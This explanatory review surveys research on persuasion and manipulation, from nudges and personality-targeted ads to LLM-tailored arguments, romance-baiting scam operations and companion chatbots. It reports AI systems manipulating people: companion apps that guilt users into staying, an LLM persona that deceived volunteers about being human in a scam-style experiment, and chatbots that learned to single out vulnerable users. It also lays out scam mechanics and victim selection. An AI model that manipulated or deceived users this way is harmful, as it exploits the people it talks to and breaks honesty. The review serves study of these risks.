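Ingratiation, which includes flattery and small favours, depends more on the persuader's judgement. A 2003 meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues found that it had modest benefits at work. In 1996, Gordon pooled 69 studies and found that it made people like the ingratiator more, but had a smaller effect on rewards such as better evaluations. It also works less well when the motive is obvious, as when an employee flatters the boss just before a pay review. Tact can help a flatterer hide the motive, but even a well-liked flatterer may not get what they want.

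### How large are the effects of nudges?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented or arranged without removing any options or greatly changing their cost. Defaults, reminders and statements about what other people do are nudges, so the average effect of nudges is a good indication of how much a designer can gain from knowing about biases. Researchers have disagreed sharply about how large it is.

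In a 2022 meta-analysis of nudges in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mertens and colleagues covered more than 200 studies and over two million people. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, or nearly half a standard deviation. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects (0.54) than changes to the information people saw (0.34) or help with following through, such as reminders (0.28). They saw signs of publication bias but judged it moderate.

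Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in the same journal and reduced the average to *d* = 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The two estimates differ because of how they treat unpublished studies. With 50 people in each group, an effect must measure about *d* = 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals reject everything below that level, a collection of studies this small will average at least 0.4 even if the nudges do nothing. Maier and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how many missing results would explain the pattern of published ones, and adjusted the average for them.

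The title of their letter, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, is stronger than their results. For defaults and other changes of structure, the corrected estimate was 0.12 and so uncertain that the data supported neither an effect nor its absence. Effects also varied widely between studies, so an average near zero can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing. Few people who have seen the pension figures doubt that automatic enrolment works.

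DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every eligible trial from the two American nudge units, whatever its result. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 8% over the control group (slightly below the figure Bowen used). In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

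These trials are the best available estimate of what routine use of behavioural science achieves, and their average effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. But hardly any of them tested changes to defaults. Most of the government nudges were new wordings or layouts for letters and emails, which is also the kind of change that a company can most easily make to a page. A designer may well find 1.4 points worth the effort of rewriting a letter. But it is a small gain from expertise, and academics' larger published effects are not good evidence that academics design better nudges.

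### Advertising matched to personality

A tactic that has little effect on average could still have a large effect on people it suits. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this in 2017 with advertisements on Facebook, which let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, though not by personality. Earlier research had linked particular likes to particular traits, so the researchers could reach groups of people who were probably extraverted or introverted without knowing anything else about them.

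In the largest of three field experiments, a beauty retailer's advertisements reached 3.1 million women in Britain. The version for extraverts showed a lively social scene, and the version for introverts was quiet and had the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw the version that matched their probable personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those who saw the other. In the other two experiments, which advertised games, matched advertisements got 30% to 40% more clicks.

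The women reached made only 390 purchases in all, or one for every 8,000 women, so matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women. The beauty experiment's design also favored matching, because it compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. An advertiser without personality data would normally send everyone a neutral version, so part of the difference may be purchases lost to the mismatch. One of the game experiments compared a matched advertisement with an ordinary one, and the matched version led to about 20% more installations.

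Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the advertisements at random. Its software sends each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the women who saw a matched version may have been more likely to respond anyway. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but it's difficult to be sure without random assignment.

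Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had made similar methods notorious by claiming it could target American voters by personality. It later said it had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

### Tailored arguments

Language models have made it much easier to write a different argument for each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political affiliation. Compared with human opponents who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with them raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81%, although the confidence interval runs from 26% to 161%.

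That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the facts, though it is often quoted as the effect of personalisation. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by about 21% compared with human opponents, a difference that could have been due to chance. Dividing one result by the other suggests that the facts raised the odds by about 50%, but with wide uncertainty. The same facts did not measurably help human debaters.

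Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) directly compared tailored and untailored written messages. They asked 8,587 people about themselves and had GPT-4 write a political message on the spot, with or without using the answers. Tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and the results are compatible with tailoring doing anything from reducing the shift by about 3.6 points to increasing it by 0.8. Using more or different facts about the person did not help.

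Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of tailoring a conversation to the participant. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The second method trained models on past conversations, along with nine further facts about each person, including age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a reward model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a single line of instructions about using facts added 2.29 points.

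The unpersonalised model could still read everything the participant typed, answer objections and ask what worried them. These experiments therefore measured how much prior information about a person adds to a conversation with them. It might add more to an advertisement, which can't ask questions, but Hackenburg and Margetts used single messages and found no gain there either.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied a form of targeting that doesn't require writing for a particular person. They tested existing American political advertisements on a large sample, used machine learning to predict which one would work best on which kind of person, and then tested the predictions on new people. When all the advertisements argued for the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by 70% or more on average. But almost all of this advantage came from one of the two policies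 studied, and targeting people by more than one characteristic added no detectable benefit. Targeting helped less when the aim was to choose which policy to talk about.

### Why some studies find gains and others don't

The studies measured different outcomes, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Matz and colleagues counted rare purchases and reported relative changes, such as a 50% rise, which can look large when the baseline is one in 8,000. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on a 100-point scale and reported a 0.43-point shift. A 2024 study by Matz and others, which found that people preferred messages ChatGPT had matched to their personality, relied mainly on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that some of the conflict comes from different definitions and methods of personalisation.

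How effective tailoring looks depends as much on what it is compared with. It looks most effective compared with a mismatched advertisement or a human debater, and least effective compared with a good message sent to everybody. For a campaign that already has a good general message, only the last comparison shows what it would gain by collecting personal data.

The remaining difference lies in the data and how well they predict each person's response. The selection formula for A/B tests, r × t × E(k), also works here, but t is now the standard deviation across people of their reactions to a message, after subtracting its average effect, and r is the correlation between predicted and true reactions. With ten messages that are equally good on average, E(k) is again 1.54. If t is 1 percentage point and personal data give an r of 0.2, choosing the best message for each person gains 0.3 points.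 If t is 3 points and r is 0.5, the gain is 2.3 points.

People seem to differ little in which political arguments persuade them. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that people of different parties and backgrounds usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they get the same information. If so, even a perfect profile could not add much, because the same argument would be nearly the best one for everyone. Tastes in cosmetics or games probably differ more, which would give advertisers more to gain from tailoring. Tappin and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, because one characteristic captured whatever difference there was between people and the others added no predictive power.

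A manipulator could also use personal data to decide whom to target. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users, but it had notes or replies that revealed their vulnerability. Real people were harder to sort in an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which tested whether 27 variables, including personality, age, education, self-esteem and trust in AI, predicted how participants' decisions changed. Testing each variable in both financial and emotional scenarios made 54 tests, and chance alone should produce two or three significant results. There were two. Lower self-esteem went with more harmful financial decisions, and people who felt more bound to return favours made better emotional decisions. None of the five personality traits that the assistants knew about was a significant predictor. With only 233 participants, the experiment could have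 missed a modest relationship, but those personality scores would have given an assistant very little help in choosing whom to target.

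## Manipulation over weeks: scams and companion chatbots

A fraudster who poses as a friend for two months has more time to learn about someone than a persuader in a ten-minute chat, but also more chances to slip up. They must remember what both sides have said, keep a false life story consistent, judge when to ask for money, and recover when the victim gets suspicious. This makes it the kind of manipulation most likely to take rare skill. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort, also form relationships that last weeks, but their makers want people to keep using them.

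### The division of labour in a romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. Scammers call this "pig butchering", comparing victims to pigs fattened before slaughter (Acharya and Holz, *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, 2024). Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

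The researchers call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker. In the first, operators contact large numbers of strangers and drop those with little money or interest. In the second, they send friendly messages for weeks or months under an invented identity, usually posing as someone attractive and successful who gradually brings up investing. In the third, a senior staff member takes over and leads the victim to the fake site. The victim can often withdraw some early "profits", but then comes under pressure to invest more and has to pay made-up fees to get any money out.

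In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The paper's summary applies this figure to scam labour in general, though other operations may divide the work differently. The remaining 13% handled the third stage, management, money laundering and technical systems, so less than 13% of staff had jobs that depended on expert persuasion.

New operators needed no experience. They worked from playbooks that covered how to keep a conversation going, answer objections and maintain an invented identity. One survivor recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also being trained extensively in how to manipulate people, with lessons on a personality test. Writing a playbook required an understanding of the victims, but once senior staff had written one, hundreds of workers could use it. The fake investment site was also easy to get. Another survivor had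 heard that a copy with its source code cost a little over $200.

Insiders agreed that the last stage went to specialists, who had to read emotional cues and respond to resistance. A mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. This is some evidence that long deception needs expertise, but nobody has compared the specialists with ordinary operators at the same task. Managers may also keep the last stage to themselves because that is when the money changes hands.

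The overall plan seems less demanding, because letting victims withdraw early profits before taking everything resembles the strategy that Dezfouli and colleagues' program learned by trial and error in the trust game.

### Choosing victims instead of convincing them

A scammer who can find trusting people has less need to win over sceptical ones. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this idea to explain why fraudulent emails about African fortunes are so implausible. According to the summary in StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), the scammer's largest cost is dealing with the people who reply, some of whom realise it is a scam and never pay. A ridiculous email stops most of these sceptics from replying at all.

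The trade-off is easy to write down:

profit = VG − (V + F)C

V is the number of people who reply and eventually pay, F is the number who reply but never pay, G is the amount taken from each victim, and C is the cost of dealing with one reply. Suppose G is $2,000 and C is $20. A plausible email that draws replies from 40 people who will pay and 10,000 who won't loses $120,800. An absurd email that draws replies from 25 people who will pay and 500 who won't makes $39,500.

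Herley shows that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack drops sharply. His argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show that scammers understand this. CBS News' *Why do Nigerian email scammers say they're from Nigeria?* reports that scammers "actively encourage" scepticism, but they may only be copying old emails that still make money. Scammers who copied a less profitable email would tend to give up.

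Romance scammers select victims more deliberately. Gressel and colleagues found that operators asked early on about people's jobs, daily lives and investment experience, and looked for loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They dropped people who kept expressing doubts. The people who reached the specialists in the last stage had thus proved unusually trusting, so it is hard to judge the specialists' skill from the money they took.

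Language models could make this kind of selection less important. If a program reduced the cost of handling a reply from $20 to $1, the plausible email would make $69,960 and the absurd one $49,475. Pursuing more doubtful people would then be profitable, and skill at persuading them would be worth more.

### A week with a language model

To test whether a language model could handle the middle stage, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteers to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people enrolled, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished.

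The researchers' program supplied much of what a long deception requires. It summarised each day's chat and gave the model those summaries along with the last 20 messages. A written life story helped keep the false identity consistent. The program also split replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, and kept the AI partner offline at night. After a long silence, a language model judged whether the volunteer would welcome a message. The human partners had similar identities, and both kinds of partner followed a seven-day agenda based on scam playbooks.

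Volunteers trusted the model more overall than the human partners (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) installed the model's app, and four (18%) installed the human partners' app. Gressel and colleagues call this gap significant, but because every volunteer dealt with both partners, significance depends on how many installed both apps. By an exact test for paired results, p would be 0.03 if all four who installed the human partners' app also installed the model's, and at least 0.07 otherwise.

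Some volunteers may also have found the productivity app recommended by the model more useful than the puzzle app recommended by the human partners. The human partners had six hours of training and were not scammers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would beat an experienced criminal.

Patience may explain much of the model's advantage. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called it a very good listener who was "interested in everything I had to say". The human partners took part during their normal working duties and could hardly be as attentive. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the speed and length of their AI's replies, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Nobody has yet tested a similar restriction in a week-long friendship.

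When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. One volunteer asked whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. But after learning that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so there must have been real differences to notice. The model seems to have passed as human largely because the volunteers had no strong reason to doubt that it was.

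The experiment also provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers wrote the plan. The model could follow it for a week and adapt its messages to the replies, but it didn't have to decide how to get a stranger to do as it asked. A useful comparison would be a program with the same memory and identity whose only instruction was to be good company until the request on day seven. If it got as many people to install the app, the plan would have added nothing. Real scammers also spend longer on their targets and ask for much more than an app installation.

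Individual messages in the first two stages need not be manipulative. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations covering these stages, and every alarm was false. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of a set of artificial tax scams, which contained urgent threats.

### AI in real scam operations

From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one operator using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported a program that handled the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, since trafficked labour was still cheaper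 than access to a model.

Police and United Nations reports from 2026 describe wider use of AI but give little detail about what it achieves. INTERPOL (2026) claims that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods and that AI agents can plan and carry out entire campaigns. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* (2026) presents the profit figure as something investigators believe. Even if the figure is correct, AI may not explain the whole difference, because groups that use it may also be larger and better organised. The claim about agents also doesn't show how often they have run a campaign. By late 2025, trafficked workers in scam centres came from nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 early that year, which suggests that the centres were still recruiting people.

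The UN's crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), reports that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools as a service. Buyers need less technical skill, much like a shop owner who installs a ready-made countdown timer. Another UN report, described by Fortune (2026), found that criminals in the region use generative AI and deepfakes for sexual extortion. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) says that scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand may have cost victims as much as $114.1 billion in 2025. That total includes scams that didn't use AI.

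### What companion chatbots write after a goodbye

A companion chatbot can try to keep people talking when they want to leave, which they often signal by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data included a farewell, and that longer conversations were more likely to include one.

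The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app and checked the replies to the goodbyes for emotional manipulation, such as complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints that the chatbot would suffer, or promises of one more thing to tell. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. The paper's summary calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although none involved a human user.

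De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that the behaviour depends on what an app is designed for. Their audit can't show whether any company planned the behaviour. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly selected popular characters, and a chatbot playing a possessive lover may beg the user to stay because such characters do so in fiction. Training on user approval could also have made these replies more common without anyone asking for them.

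To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six fixed replies. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

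The paper claims that such replies raise engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply gained only 82 seconds, and the study did not measure whether people came back the next day. In a sample of 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger partly explained why people answered the others. Enjoyment explained none of the effects.

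These replies were the same for everyone, so they required no knowledge of the user. They also worked without an established relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

Some of the replies also caused resentment. When 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary company's chatbot, their average intention to stop using the app was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user by the arm, and 70 after it claimed to exist only for the user. After the "one more thing" reply it was 43, not significantly different from neutral, although readers found that reply more manipulative than the neutral one. A company that tracked both how long users stayed and how much they complained could therefore settle on the "one more thing" reply without knowing why it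 worked. However, the scores reflect readers' stated intentions, and regular users might react differently.

### Attachment over a month

A longer experiment suggests that attachment can grow without any plan to create it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model's replies were by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one setting, which stayed the same throughout.

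Compared with the colder models, the warmer ones made people 6.0 percentage points sadder when conversations ended and raised their wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. People found the warmer models less engaging over time, and these models' lead on that measure shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The warmer models had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, so a designer who maximised warmth would have produced less of it.

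Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the model could remember earlier chats. Participants noticed the memory, but it mostly made no difference, except that the chatbot seemed slightly more like a friend and AI seemed more conscious. A scammer has to remember details of a victim's life to avoid discovery, but these participants already knew they were talking to a program. The result also fits the small benefits of personalizing political conversations.

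About 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it is a change in ratings over a month, not a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

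Another four-week experiment had less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. After adjustment for time spent, people with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. That difference is hard to interpret because the engaging voice also kept people talking longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

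People may also return to a chatbot because it helps them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that on four of the seven days of an experiment, people who had just talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely than a control group. But they rated their loneliness right after each chat, and Kirk and colleagues found that the mood lift from a warmer model faded over the month.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link with wellbeing in the researchers' analysis. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the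 link could also exist because people who were already isolated or unhappy turned to the chatbot for company.
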